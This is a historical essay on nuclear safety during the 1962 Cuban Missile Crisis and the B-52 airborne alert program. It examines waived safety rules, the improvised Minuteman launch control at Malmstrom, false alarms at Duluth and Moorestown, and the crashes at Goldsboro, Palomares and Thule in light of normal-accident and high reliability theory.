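At Williams, the division's munitions chief watched a contract worker pump fuel out of an aircraft instead of into it. The worker's truck overflowed and spilled at least 15 gallons of jet fuel on the ground. When he climbed into the cab to start the engine, several people grabbed him by the collar and pulled him out. Fire crews were already on hand. The munitions chief thought that only Air Force personnel should refuel armed aircraft. An airman had been standing at the aircraft, as procedure required, but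 the problem was at the truck. Nobody had waived a rule, but the alert had moved armed aircraft to a place where the people working around them lacked the experience the rules depended on.

Guards were scarce too. By 26 October the Great Lakes division had sent 84 air policemen, about one in eight of its total, to its dispersal fields. At Hulman the fighters were parked beside a main road. Crews at these fields also had to unload nuclear weapons with a minimum of people and equipment. Yet when an Air Force safety team toured the Great Lakes fields in mid-November, it found nothing wrong with how crews handled the weapons, and the dispersal ended without a nuclear accident. High reliability theorists could fairly say that training had made up for much of what the fields lacked.

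#### Waivers without a list

Gerhart's order had overridden the safety rules without mentioning them, and explicit waivers followed within days. On 26 October ADC allowed its division commanders to set aside operational and safety limits on all three types of fighter at DEFCON 3 or above. Local commanders could keep aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons indefinitely, and could waive the safety criteria for high explosives for 72 hours in an emergency.

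The staff in the Pacific Northwest then found they did not know which limits they could now ignore. Various headquarters had imposed restrictions over the years in separate documents. One concerned the F-106's external fuel tanks, and another the suits that pilots wore above 50,000 feet. The staff were still searching for the rest well after the crisis ended. A commander who uses a general waiver may therefore not know which protections he has given up.

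Smaller waivers removed safety margins that ADC had added deliberately. Fighters released their nuclear rockets with small explosive cartridges. Under the basic technical manual, crews could use some types of cartridge ten times, but in peacetime ADC allowed only one use. The extra loading and unloading soon caused a shortage, and on 23 October the northwestern division went back to the manual's limit, which kept its crews within the original specification but without ADC's added precaution.

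The most serious dispute was about flights that moved nuclear weapons between bases. On 24 October CONAD told crews to carry the MB-1 with a safety pin in place and the ejection cartridges removed. This made an accidental firing or release less likely, but it also prevented a pilot in trouble from jettisoning the weapon, which Air Force rules allowed when landing with it would be more dangerous. The California division warned that even a simple emergency could now lead to the loss of an aircraft, because commanders would hesitate to recommend an emergency landing with a weapon so vulnerable to fire. It stopped its ferry flights and complained. ADC replied that the Joint Chiefs had approved the arrangement and that CONAD's instructions took precedence during the crisis.

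A squadron commander in the Pacific Northwest made the same objection and suggested using cargo aircraft, which had a second engine. His division was not equipped to carry assembled weapons on them. It would have had to take the weapons apart, crate them and wait three to five days for transport, so it kept using fighters. Both sides were arguing for safety. CONAD had reduced the risk of one kind of accident but increased the risk of another, and the two headquarters still disagreed at the end of the year.

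Gerhart knew that the dispersing fighters carried nuclear weapons, since his headquarters confirmed the order when officers questioned it. The Joint Chiefs knew how crews were carrying weapons on the later ferry flights. It is less clear whether President Kennedy knew about either. ADC's commanders cannot have known all the limits they lifted on 26 October if their own divisions could not list them.

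### Safeguards bypassed on the spot

In October 1962 the Minuteman missile was so new that none was on alert yet. At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, builders had finished the first group of ten silos and the underground centre that controlled them. Troy Hallsell (2021), official historian of the base's missile wing, writes in *Building Malmstrom’s Minuteman Missile Fields in Central Montana, 1960-1963* that the wing accepted the missiles before the contractors had finished testing them. General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, told the wing's commander, Colonel Burton Andrus, to find out whether he could get all ten ready and to find a way to launch them.

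As a safeguard, the designers had made every launch depend on commands from two separate control centres, but Malmstrom had only one. Andrus's men got round this by installing part of a second centre's equipment in the first, so that a double crew could give both commands from the same room. The first missile went on alert at 3:07 p.m. on 27 October, the day of Maultsby's flight, and all ten were on alert five days later. People in the wing were working 16-hour days, and the maintenance crew had never seen a live nuclear warhead before.

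Hallsell presents the episode as a success, quoting Andrus's belief that nobody had yet invented a weapon system "that professional airmen could not outsmart". His short article for the sixtieth anniversary, *Missile Crisis spurs untested ICBM usage* (Hallsell, 2022), repeats that line and says the airmen had to "kluge the system". It leaves out the two-centre requirement, so readers cannot tell that the airmen had bypassed a safety feature. Hallsell is franker in the longer account, which includes Andrus's admission that he was nervous, because being 99 per cent sure of avoiding an accidental launch was not good enough when a mistake could start a world war.

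In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan was concerned that such improvisation weakened the safeguards on launch. The two-centre design protected against a disloyal or mistaken crew, or a fault in one centre's equipment, because the other centre would not be affected. The arrangement at Malmstrom still needed four people to turn keys, but they were now in the same room, where they would hear the same rumours and an intruder or electrical fault could reach both sets of equipment. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one condition defeats several safeguards at once.

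Suppose, for illustration, that each centre has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sending a false launch command. If the centres fail independently, the chance that both send one is one in a million. If they share a room and one fault in ten affects both, that chance rises to about one in ten thousand, roughly a hundred times as high. In symbols, it rises from *q*² to about *βq*, where *q* is the chance of a false command from one centre and *β* is the share of faults that affect both.

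SAC asked for an immediate technical evaluation of the risk of accidental launch, and the missiles passed. It then ordered crews to close the silos' steel lids, disconnect the explosive charges that opened them, and lock the lids by hand. If a missile ignited by accident, it would explode in its silo instead of flying to the Soviet Union. This safeguard did not depend on the altered wiring, but it made the missiles slower to use, because maintenance crews would have had to reconnect the charges and then run to safety.

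The locked lids greatly weaken the case that Malmstrom came close to starting a war by accident. But they did not restore the original level of safety, because an explosion in a silo with a nuclear warhead on top of the missile would still have been a grave accident. The evaluation was also done in a hurry to replace tests the contractors hadn't finished, and a quick check is most likely to miss the unfamiliar combinations of faults that worried Perrow.

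Hallsell and Sagan can both be right about Malmstrom. The airmen needed great skill to get the missiles ready in days, and the same skill enabled them to defeat a protection that less capable people would have had to leave alone. This complicates high reliability theory, which holds that safety depends on expert staff who are free to solve problems on the spot. Expertise and freedom help when staff need to fix a fault, but they can make the system less safe when a safeguard stands in the way of the mission.

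Power had asked the wing to find a way round the usual launch arrangements, so the decision came from the top of SAC, although airmen at Malmstrom improvised the method. How much anyone above SAC knew is uncertain. By 3 November SAC had 186 missiles on alert, but an official in Washington could not have told from that total that ten of them depended on a single improvised control room.

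## How improvised arrangements produce failures with no peacetime counterpart

The control room at Malmstrom was one of many improvisations in October 1962. Alerts bring together units, equipment and procedures that have never worked together before, and Sagan claims that some accidents can start only from such combinations. An accident counts as one of these if at least one step leading to it required a condition that the alert had created.

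Much of what went wrong in those weeks fails this test. On 8 November a fighter burned at Wurtsmith Air Force Base in Michigan after the cap on an external tank failed and fuel spilled into the air intake. On 19 November an F-106 ran into the barrier at Duluth, Minnesota, when its pilot abandoned a take-off too late to stop. McMullen and colleagues count neither accident as a direct result of the alert. The fire may still be linked to it, because ADC had recently let commanders waive limits on flying with external tanks.

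Some of the alarming incidents could also have happened in peacetime. On the evening of 1 November, an Air National Guard pilot off the mouth of the Columbia River saw an unknown aircraft circling and dropping flares. It seemed to take evasive action when he approached. It was probably a Navy rescue aircraft practising night illumination, though the crisis made the encounter more alarming.

### The test launch from Vandenberg

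Before the crisis, the Air Force had scheduled a test of an Atlas long-range missile at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. After DEFCON 3 took effect, crews began putting nuclear weapons on the missiles around it but left its test nose section in place. They launched it at four in the morning on 26 October. According to the passage from Sagan's book that Arms Control Wonk quotes, political leaders in Washington had given no further order and did not know about the launch. At the time, they were closely watching the readiness of the Soviet missiles in Cuba.

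Michael Krepon, who wrote the post, says nine warheads were added at Vandenberg. He wonders whether the base commander failed to see the connection or wanted to send Moscow a message. A simpler explanation is that an approved test goes ahead unless somebody cancels it, and the officials with the best reason to cancel this one did not know about it.

The Air Force had planned the launch at the normal alert level, so it could have happened without the alert, but the armed missiles around it were there because of the alert. A Soviet officer who knew about them and detected a missile rising from the same base might have taken it for the first shot of a war. As Krepon points out, though, the Soviet Union had no warning satellite in orbit in 1962. Soviet fears would also have come largely from the crisis itself, whatever was happening at Vandenberg. Crews at the base were also handling test and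 war missiles side by side and could have confused them, but Sagan's passage mentions no such mistake.

Vandenberg therefore passes the test only weakly. The alert made a routine launch more dangerous, but there is no sign that anyone misread it.

### The alarm at Duluth

Late on 25 October, a guard at the air-defence direction centre in Duluth saw a figure climbing the fence and fired at it. The sabotage alarm spread as far as the Pine Tree Line, a chain of radar stations mostly in Canada, and dozens of armed squads deployed. Investigators concluded that the intruder was a large animal, probably a bear.

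There are two accounts of how the alarm affected the fighters. Sagan gives one in *The Duluth Bear That Could've Blown Up the World* (2021), an article on the Minnesota news site Racket. In his version, a wiring mistake at Volk Field, a Wisconsin National Guard airfield hosting dispersed F-106s, made the sabotage alarm set off the klaxon that signalled a Soviet attack. The pilots started the engines of their nuclear-armed fighters. A commander at Volk telephoned Duluth, learned that there was no attack, and drove onto the runway with his lights flashing to stop them.

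McMullen and colleagues describe a false start at Duluth itself. When the klaxon sounded, the 11th squadron could not tell what the signal meant. As a precaution, it "flushed" its alert aircraft, meaning it ordered them to take off at once to escape a missile attack. The squadron recalled them before any had left the ground, and the base later changed its klaxon system.

The accounts agree that a guard probably mistook a bear for a saboteur, that an alarm misled or confused the fighter crews, and that people stopped the F-106s before take-off. They disagree about the place and about what was wrong with the alarm, and only Sagan's version includes the car on the runway. Both accounts could be true, because the 11th squadron had aircraft at both fields. It dispersed seven F-106s to Volk, where they arrived on 23 October, and kept ten at Duluth.

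Sagan worked from declassified documents, and a pilot's memory supports his account. Dan Barry, who was waiting on the tarmac at Volk that night, told the La Crosse Tribune in 2009 that he had almost expected to see nuclear missiles coming in. But although the 11th squadron's aircraft at Volk were on fifteen minutes' notice, its crews were officially on one hour's, so pilots did not have to be sitting by their aircraft. An advantage of the Duluth version is that ADC's historians wrote it within months, drawing on the history of the fighter group at Duluth. However, they wrote in haste, and they say in their foreword that they made no attempt to assess the events.

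Whether the case passes the test depends on which version is right. At Duluth, the squadron kept nuclear-armed fighters on alert even in peacetime, so a bear on the fence and a misunderstood klaxon could have started the same sequence then. The alert could have made the consequences worse, because eight of the ten fighters there now carried nuclear weapons, and it probably made the crews quicker to believe in an attack. But no step in the sequence depended on the alert.

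Volk Field, by contrast, was fully operational only during summer training, and nuclear-armed F-106s did not normally stand on alert there. In Sagan's version, the failure therefore clearly had no peacetime counterpart, even if the faulty wiring was years old.

Neither false start came close to causing a general war. Sagan told Racket that there would have been "many steps" between a false start and a war. He worried that each F-106, like the F-102s in Alaska, had only one pilot to decide whether to fire. A pilot who took off believing that war had begun would have been looking for bombers to shoot at, and many of the bombers over North America that week were American.

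The alert also changed how people interpreted small faults such as a dead telephone line, which in an ordinary week would have been left to the repair crew. Several radar sites briefly lost their telephone lines or mains power, and some of these failures set off sabotage alarms too. One station on the Pine Tree Line lost contact with its headquarters on 25 October. Its commander got through on a commercial line and arranged for a transport aircraft to circle overhead as a radio relay, but engineers restored the connection before he needed the aircraft.

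### Bombers among the fighters

SAC and ADC both had plans to disperse their aircraft to protect them from a Soviet attack. Early on 23 October, eight B-47 bombers landed at Duluth with 45 support staff. McMullen and colleagues quote an account that calls the bombers' arrival "a complete surprise" to the airport and the local Guard unit. The newcomers did not know about the hazards on the runways or how much weight the taxiways could bear. The Guard gave up its parking area to the bombers and moved its fighters to a closed runway.

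Four more B-47s landed at Milwaukee, four at Hulman Field in Indiana and four at Clinton County in Ohio. Local newspapers noticed the bombers, but air-defence press officers could not explain them because they knew little more than the reporters. The next day four more arrived at Oxnard in California, where nobody in the fighter group had heard of the plan. The group had to request a waiver of the rules on safe distances between explosives.

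Seven of the nine fighter squadrons in ADC's Great Lakes division shared their home bases with strategic forces. Fighters from some of these squadrons flew to Hulman and Clinton County on 22 October, and the bombers joined them a day later. Each command's plan made sense alone, but together the plans recreated the concentration of aircraft that both were meant to avoid. A single attack on either field could again have destroyed bombers and fighters, and a fire among one command's aircraft could have spread to the other's.

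This arrangement existed only because of the alert, so it passes the test. But it did not lead to an accident, so it is better described as a new hazard than as a near miss. People could also have foreseen the clash. SAC teams had visited Duluth in 1960 and 1961, and the fighter group there once had a copy of SAC's dispersal order. But neither ADC nor the Guard at Duluth had committed to supporting the bombers.

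#### Strike routes

In a war, SAC's bombers would have to cross North America's air defences to reach the Soviet Union. Air-defence staff kept the bombers' planned routes in strike route books so that they could recognise the bombers and let them through. In October 1962 the method of supplying the routes was changing, and the books were incomplete. When DEFCON 3 took effect, air-defence headquarters across the country could not guarantee the bombers safe passage. The Great Lakes region made what McMullen and colleagues call "frantic efforts" to get the missing sheets from SAC, and compiled the last of them in early November.

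The risk that nuclear-armed fighters might not recognise the bombers existed before the alert, because the books were already incomplete. If war had broken out on an ordinary day that October, the same bombers would have met the same defences with the same pages missing. The alert made a mistake more likely by increasing the numbers of loaded bombers and armed fighters, but it also led the staff to find the gap and fill it. This is a point in favour of high reliability theory, since people preparing seriously for war found a fault that might have gone unnoticed for longer in peacetime.

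#### Unknown aircraft at Key West

In Florida, American fighters repeatedly went up to intercept American aircraft. The Navy ran a centre at Key West that tracked reconnaissance flights, and CONAD ran another that controlled the air-defence fighters. SAC had a liaison officer there to explain its own flights over and around Cuba, but it withdrew him on 23 October. From then on, SAC's flight plans came by teletype and were always late, so the Navy centre could not identify the aircraft in time. CONAD's controllers had to treat them as unknown and send fighters to look at them.

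SAC objected to these interceptions. CONAD responded by forbidding fighters to lock their radar onto SAC aircraft. Locking on means holding one target continuously in the radar beam, as a fighter does when preparing to fire. The pilots could not follow the order as written, because they were going up to find out whose aircraft these were. Colonel Theo Diltz, who commanded the air-defence task force at Key West, asked CONAD whether he should change the standard procedure, but received no reply. The problem ended when a SAC representative returned and kept a direct telephone line open to his headquarters.

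By the end of October, the Navy and the Air Force were each flying five to eight low-level missions a day over western Cuba. Between 12 and 24 escort fighters patrolled just south of the zone in which CONAD had to identify every aircraft. The Navy centre controlled only the Navy's escorts, and nobody controlled the Air Force's. CONAD's own fighters and rescue aircraft were flying in the same area. On 27 October, two F-106s under CONAD's control intercepted a flight of F-100 fighters that another American command had sent up from Homestead Air Force Base, near Miami. An investigation followed, and the F-100 flight leader lost his post. The commands later agreed that Diltz's task force would control all the escorts.

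The danger was limited because the interceptors CONAD had sent to Florida carried conventional weapons and their pilots still had to report before destroying a suspect aircraft. Even so, a confused American crew might have shot down another American aircraft, and that week Washington could easily have blamed Cuba at first.

Key West is harder to judge by this test. The sky was crowded because of the reconnaissance campaign, which President Kennedy could have ordered without raising the alert level. The alert added fighters and reduced tolerance for unknown aircraft, so it seems to have worsened a problem that the crisis had created.

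Canada's two-day delay in joining the alert caused another unexpected problem. In September, the air-defence sector based at Bangor, Maine, had moved under a regional headquarters near Montreal, which a Canadian officer commanded. This worked while both countries were at the same alert level. When only the United States went to DEFCON 3, American forces in Maine had a regional commander whose government had not joined the operation. On 27 October CONAD put the sector under an American regional headquarters for the rest of the crisis. Neither the reorganisation nor the rule that let Canada decide for itself was a mistake, but the combination caused a problem only when one country raised its alert level without the other.

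### The false missile report of 28 October

The United States had built its main missile-warning radars to face north, towards the Soviet Union. During the crisis it improvised a watch on Cuba, code-named Falling Leaves, using radars from other programmes, including one at Moorestown, New Jersey.

Just before 9 a.m. on 28 October, operators at Moorestown told NORAD headquarters that a nuclear attack was under way. They expected a missile to hit near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. The warning went out to all of NORAD, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, a fact sheet from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that wants missiles taken off high alert. Before anyone took further action, NORAD learned that nothing had exploded at the expected time.

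The radar operators at Moorestown were running a test tape that simulated a missile launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. Other radars that should have been watching the same area were off. Another facility would normally have told them that a satellite was due, but it was busy with other work because of the crisis.

| Step | Could it have happened at the normal alert level? |
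|---|---|
| Moorestown watches for missiles from Cuba | No. The watch was an emergency arrangement |
| Operators run a tape of a launch from Cuba | Not as part of this watch, although other sites used test data in peacetime |
| A satellite comes over the horizon | Yes |
| Nobody warns the operators about the satellite | Possibly, through an ordinary lapse, but here the cause was crisis work |
| No second radar contradicts the report | Unclear, because the fact sheet gives no reason why the other radars were off |

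Of all the cases, this one most clearly has no peacetime counterpart. Without the emergency watch, Moorestown would not have been reporting attacks from Cuba to NORAD. The crisis that led to the new radar watch also removed the service that would have explained what its operators saw.

False warnings also happened in peacetime. On 5 October 1960, a radar at Thule in Greenland reported dozens of Soviet missiles when the moon rose over Norway, and in 1979 a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's displays. The Moorestown report combined features of both, with a real object in the sky and a simulation on the screen. A sceptic could therefore say that the alert only produced a new version of an old mistake.

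The incidents differed in what officers could check. In 1960 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York, which gave officers a good reason to doubt that his forces were attacking. In 1979 they had working satellites and radars to consult. In 1962 the circumstances made an attack from Cuba more plausible, and the overlapping radars were silent. The decisive check was whether Tampa had been hit at 9:02, which would be too late for a commander who had to act before the missile landed.

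The Union of Concerned Scientists took its account of this episode from Sagan's book, so the two do not count as independent evidence.

#### Why ADC stopped its exercises

ADC's staff had foreseen this kind of mistake. Air-defence crews normally trained by watching simulated attacks on the same equipment they would use in a war. The Great Lakes region stopped all such exercises when the alert began on 22 October because, McMullen and colleagues explain, the possibility of someone mistaking a simulation for a real attack was "too horrible to contemplate". The Pacific Northwest cancelled both live and simulated exercises on 26 October, two days before Moorestown ran its tape.

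The ban covered training at air-defence headquarters and evidently did not stop an improvised missile watch from testing its equipment. The region's staff had correctly identified the danger but could remove it only from activities they knew about and controlled.

The ban also meant that crews in the control centres would gradually lose their skill for lack of practice. The Great Lakes region worked out procedures for keeping real and simulated pictures apart, and resumed crew training on 14 November. It found it could restore the live picture in less than fifteen minutes. That was probably fast enough against bombers, which would take hours to arrive, but would have been far too slow against a missile from Cuba.

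The ban on exercises made false alarms less frequent, but it may also have made the remaining ones more convincing. A pilot who hears a klaxon on a normal night can suspect a drill. If he knows that his command has cancelled its drills, he has one less innocent explanation. No direct evidence shows that this influenced the pilots at Duluth or Volk, though it would fit their behaviour.

### Why drills did not reveal the combinations

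Perrow's count of possible pairs of failures can also be made for units on alert. Suppose that *n* units are active at the same time. Each can affect *n* − 1 others, so if we count every pair once, the number of possible pairs is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

The dispersal of 22 October involved 28 fighter squadrons and 16 airfields. The squadrons alone form 378 possible pairs. Counting each airfield as a unit too makes 44 units and 946 pairs, which is 57 per cent more units but two and a half times as many pairs. Each further unit, such as a detachment of SAC bombers, adds as many new pairs as there are units already active.

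Some failures, like the one at Moorestown, happen only when more than two things coincide. The number of possible groups of three rises about fourfold, from 3,276 to 13,244.

These figures count opportunities for interaction and do not measure risk. A squadron in Maine, for example, has little to do with an airfield in California. An alert also removes some interactions, since commanders cancel training flights, inspections and exercises. But people have had years to get used to most of the interactions that disappear. Many of the new ones have never occurred before, so nobody has been able to learn which are dangerous.

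By June 1962, ADC's Great Lakes division had flown 312 practice sorties to its dispersal fields, including 42 to Hulman and 36 to Clinton County, and 99 per cent of the combat crews had completed dispersal training. The drills were realistic enough to expose faults. In May, 14 fighters flew without notice to Phelps-Collins Field in Michigan, where there were too few ladders and tow bars. Half the crews had forgotten safety pins for their aircraft. Pilots then had to try to take off within five minutes, using a winding, unlit taxiway more than a mile long.

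In July, twelve F-106s flew to Hulman during another exercise. The Guard's ground crews had no advance notice and did not know the aircraft, but they had all twelve ready to fly again in about ninety minutes. The exercise was a success, but it tested only ADC's plan and could not show what would happen when SAC carried out its own plan at the same field. Separate drills by each command would not have revealed the clash at Hulman, however well they went.

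A joint drill might have revealed it, but the drill would have had to involve several commands, and preferably the Canadian government. It would have been expensive, and a foreign observer could have mistaken it for preparation for war. The planners would also have had to choose which combinations to include, which is difficult when nobody has thought of the dangerous ones.

High reliability theorists reasonably reply that an organisation need not foresee every combination if its people can deal with surprises. McMullen and colleagues partly support this, reporting that some of the plans in California worked mainly because experienced staff were there to improvise. At Duluth the Guard found room for the bombers, and at Key West Diltz and his colleagues eventually agreed on who controlled which aircraft. But people had hours or days to solve these problems. In Sagan's account of Volk, the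 commander had only as long as it takes a fighter to reach the runway, and the people at Moorestown had a few minutes at most.

The commands began looking for such clashes after the crisis. ADC's staff in California concluded that the military needed a master plan for dispersal. On 28 and 29 November they met at Edwards Air Force Base, which ADC wanted as a refuge for one of its squadrons. They learned that SAC, Tactical Air Command and the military's air transport service also planned to use it, and that the base had already promised first priority to a fleet of TWA airliners.

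## Bombers kept in the air: what a standing high alert did to accident rates

The Cuban alert ended within weeks, and none of its false starts led to a nuclear weapons accident. Airborne alert lasted about ten years, and at least four B-52s crashed on alert flights with nuclear weapons aboard. Airborne alert is a fairer test of high reliability theory than a sudden crisis, because SAC had time to train its crews, redesign the routes and learn from each crash.

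### How airborne alert worked

In July 1958, as SAC prepared for the arrival of Soviet long-range missiles, military briefers asked President Eisenhower to let some of SAC's bombers fly armed. Under the plan in *Briefing for the President on SAC Operations with Sealed-Pit Weapons* (1958), a B-52 would leave Loring Air Force Base in Maine every six hours, carrying two nuclear weapons, and stay up for 20 hours. For about 18 of those hours it would have enough fuel to reach Soviet targets, so three bombers would always be within range.

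The first trial, called Head Start, ran from September to December 1958, and its crews flew with live weapons from 3 October. They refuelled once in the air. For the second trial, in 1959, SAC wanted 24-hour flights with two refuellings, which would cost an extra $20 million over four months. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records that Defense Secretary Neil McElroy saw no current military need for an airborne alert. Eisenhower approved the trial but worried that it would create pressure to continue. He ordered officials to describe it as "advance training".

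From 1961 the flights were code-named Chrome Dome. According to the Nuclear Information Project's *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland*, the main routes crossed Greenland, passed over Spain into the Mediterranean, and ran from Alaska towards Japan. Each bomber usually carried either four B28 hydrogen bombs or two larger ones. About a dozen bombers were in the air at any time, and many more during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

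#### What the planners expected

Airborne alert depended on sealed-pit bombs, which had their nuclear material built in. In older bombs, the material sat in a capsule that crews inserted only when they needed it. In 1957 one of these older bombs fell through the bomb-bay doors of a B-36 in New Mexico, and its high explosive made a crater 25 feet across. Reese points out in *DoD nuclear mishaps* that a nuclear explosion was impossible because the capsule was still in the aircraft. Sealed-pit bombs were ready for war at once, but crews could no longer keep the nuclear material separate from the high explosive.

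Safety now depended on switches, locks, and the way the bomb's high explosive worked. A nuclear explosion required detonators all over the explosive to fire at the same moment and squeeze the nuclear material evenly. A fire or crash would normally set off the explosive at one point, which would blow the bomb apart instead. The briefers told Eisenhower that the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation was "extremely remote" and "approaches zero", but gave no figure. The weapons laboratories usually quoted odds of one in a million, often without saying whether they meant per weapon or per year. William Stevens, who worked on weapon safety at one of those laboratories, Sandia, for some 30 years, later wrote that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known", according to the National Security Archive (2022).

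Officials foresaw that a crash could scatter radioactive material. Burr (2010) recounts that John McCone of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted the first trial confined to Loring, so that a crash on take-off or landing could contaminate only one base. But the two crashes that spread contamination widely, in Spain and Greenland, began in mid-flight, far from the bombers' home bases.

### The crashes

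On 18 January 1961 SAC got permission to tell the public about the flights, provided it called them "airborne indoctrination training". Six days later, the right wing of a B-52 on airborne alert failed near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of the eight crew members died, and two four-megaton bombs fell out as the aircraft broke up.

The break-up pulled the safety pins out of the first bomb, which then went through most of its normal arming sequence. Its parachute opened and its battery started. It didn't detonate because the arm/safe switch was still on "safe". Parker Jones, who supervised weapon safety at Sandia, wrote in 1969 that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had averted a catastrophe (quoted in Vermont Public's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself*, 2013). The National Security Archive adds that the same switch had failed in other incidents.

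The second bomb's parachute did not open, and the bomb broke apart on impact. The shock moved its switch to "armed" but also damaged the contacts, according to a Sandia report described by Boing Boing (2014). The bomb might have exploded if the contacts had worked, although without a parachute it had completed less of the arming sequence than the first bomb. Recovery crews dug down 50 feet but could not find all of its uranium.

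The alert clearly put two complete hydrogen bombs aboard the Goldsboro aircraft, but it may not have caused the wing to fail. General Curtis LeMay, Power's predecessor at SAC, had told Eisenhower that the long flights would provide data on metal fatigue, so the Air Force knew that heavy flying might wear out the aircraft. However, Reese gives no cause for the Goldsboro failure, and a wing can fail on any flight.

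Seven weeks later, another bomber on airborne alert lost cabin pressure over California and had to descend to 10,000 feet. Jet engines burn more fuel at low altitude, so the bomber ran out before it could meet its tanker. The crew bailed out, and the aircraft crashed near Yuba City. The impact tore both bombs loose, but their high explosive did not detonate. This accident fits Perrow's theory better than Goldsboro does, because a manageable fault disrupted a tightly timed refuelling plan and so led to a crash.

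#### Palomares

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its tanker while refuelling near the coast of Spain, and seven of the eleven men aboard the two aircraft died. Three of the bomber's four hydrogen bombs fell on land around the village of Palomares. The high explosive in two of them detonated and scattered radioactive material, but there was no nuclear explosion. Searchers recovered the fourth bomb from the sea on 7 April. American crews shipped away about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation.

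In its official history (1991), Strategic Air Command wrote that the bomber that crashed at Palomares was "on a training mission" and that SAC's alert operations had gone "without incident" until then. But the Goldsboro and Yuba City crashes had happened five years earlier. "Training" was the label that Eisenhower had wanted and SAC had kept, and anyone who took it literally would attribute the Palomares crash to ordinary peacetime flying.

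Refuelling on a real training flight would also have exposed the crew to the risk of a collision. In October 1959 a B-52 and a tanker collided over Kentucky, killing eight people, and that bomber also carried two nuclear weapons. Reese says that nuclear weapons "are never carried on training flights", although his list includes a bomber that crashed on a training mission in 1950 with a bomb that had no nuclear capsule. If Reese is right about the 1960s, the same collision on a training flight would have killed the same men but would not have contaminated a Spanish village.

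#### Thule

The bomber that crashed in Greenland on 21 January 1968 was on a 24-hour airborne alert mission. Investigators found no sign of bad maintenance in its records, according to the U.S. Air Force (1969). A fire broke out on board, which the National Security Archive traces to a faulty heating system. The pilot tried to reach Thule Air Base, but smoke filled the cabin and the electrical power failed. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records that six of the seven crew members survived and that the empty aircraft hit the sea ice seven and a half miles from the base.

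At Thule, the high explosive in all four bombs detonated and scattered plutonium across the ice, again without a nuclear explosion. Counting the two at Palomares, the safeguard that keeps a one-point detonation from becoming nuclear had worked in all six bombs. SAC's publicity had prepared the public for such an accident. *The Perils of Chrome Dome*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes a 1961 report in Time magazine: "At worst, only the TNT in an unarmed H-bomb explodes on impact." The clean-up at Thule took four months and filled 237,000 cubic feet of storage with ice, snow and wreckage.

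All four accidents meet the strict definition of an alert-created pathway, because the bombs were in the air only for readiness. The first fault in each crash was unrelated to the alert. The heater fire in this one, for example, could have started on any flight.

### How often the bombers crashed

The official accounts give no accident rate, but their figures are enough for a rough estimate. SAC had flown more than 6,000 airborne alert missions by 1961. After that, each flight lasted about a day, so the number of bombers aloft roughly equals the number of flights per day. SAC's counts for the last day of each year from 1962 to 1967 were 12, 11, 9, 12, 3 and 4. If each count held for the whole year, SAC flew about 18,600 missions in those six years. The Cuban crisis added about 1,700, bringing the total since the start of airborne alert to about 26,000.

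The Federation of American Scientists says a dozen bombers were in the air until January 1968, which would raise the total number of flights to about 34,000. Four crashes would mean one for every 6,500 to 8,500 flights, depending on the total. At twelve flights a day, SAC should have expected to lose a nuclear-armed bomber every eighteen months to two years.

This estimate leaves out a B-52 that broke up in turbulence over Maryland in January 1964. It was carrying two bombs home after an alert mission, so it is arguably a fifth accident. The total of 6,000 may also only count flights up to the start of 1961. If so, there were several thousand more flights and the accident rate was somewhat lower.

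During the Cuban crisis, SAC launched 2,088 armed B-52 flights without a serious accident, and President Kennedy presented Power with a plaque for the command's perfect safety record. At the estimated rate of one crash in 6,500 to 8,500 flights, the chance of completing 2,088 flights without a crash is between 73 and 78 per cent. SAC's crews may have been exceptionally careful that month, but they would probably have avoided a crash even at the usual accident rate.

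SAC may have become safer with practice, as high reliability theory predicts, but four crashes are too few to prove it. Two came in the first 6,000 or so flights and two in the 20,000 or more that followed, so the crash rate apparently fell by at least two thirds. Even if the risk had never changed, though, there was about a one in five chance that at least two of the four crashes would fall in the early period. A real decline is plausible because during 1961 planners found that the routes were becoming too congested for SAC to send up many more aircraft safely, and they redesigned them.

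These numbers also don't show whether an alert flight was more likely to crash than a training flight, which would require a comparable rate for ordinary B-52 flying in the same years. Long missions with two refuellings had more chances to go wrong per flight, though perhaps not per hour. The case against airborne alert doesn't depend on this comparison, because even an average crash rate is a serious problem when every aircraft carries hydrogen bombs.

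### The bomber that watched the radar

Most bombers on airborne alert flew so that they would survive an attack. The one that crashed near Thule was also there to watch the base's early-warning radar, which would probably be the first to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. SAC kept a bomber circling over the base so that, if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether it had been destroyed.

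This arrangement proved useful at least once. On the night of 24 November 1961, SAC headquarters lost all its links to NORAD and the early-warning radars. The links were supposed to be independent, so Power had to consider that the Soviet Union might have cut them. Bomber crews across the United States started their engines. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, SAC then radioed a B-52 near Thule, which contacted the radar station, so the station had evidently not been destroyed.

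Sagan's chapter on the 1968 crash in *The Limits of Safety* also examines the relation between redundancy and reliability. He argues that the backup bomber could itself have produced a false sign of attack. SAC had three ways to learn that Thule was under attack: the radar and its communications, the bomber overhead, and the Bomb Alarm System, a network of sensors that reported nuclear explosions. A bomber crash could have affected all three.

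| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| SAC keeps a nuclear-armed bomber over Thule to watch the radar | Documented |
| Fire breaks out and the crew bails out, leaving the bomber to fly on | Documented |
| The bomber hits the radar or its communication lines | Did not happen; it crashed seven and a half miles from the base |
| A bomb causes a nuclear explosion, and the Bomb Alarm System reports it | Did not happen; the high explosive detonated without one |
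| SAC loses contact with the radar and the bomber at the same moment | Inferred from what a direct hit would have done |
| SAC concludes that the Soviet Union has attacked | Inferred from how officers would have read the signals |

It is unclear how close the third step came to happening. Wentworth, a contributor to a website on Cold War communications, reports a friend's recollection that the bomber narrowly missed the building at Thule where the undersea cable came ashore. The friend worked in that building, and the Bomb Alarm cables also ran through it. The story is second-hand, and it fits the official distance only if the aircraft passed over the base on its way down.

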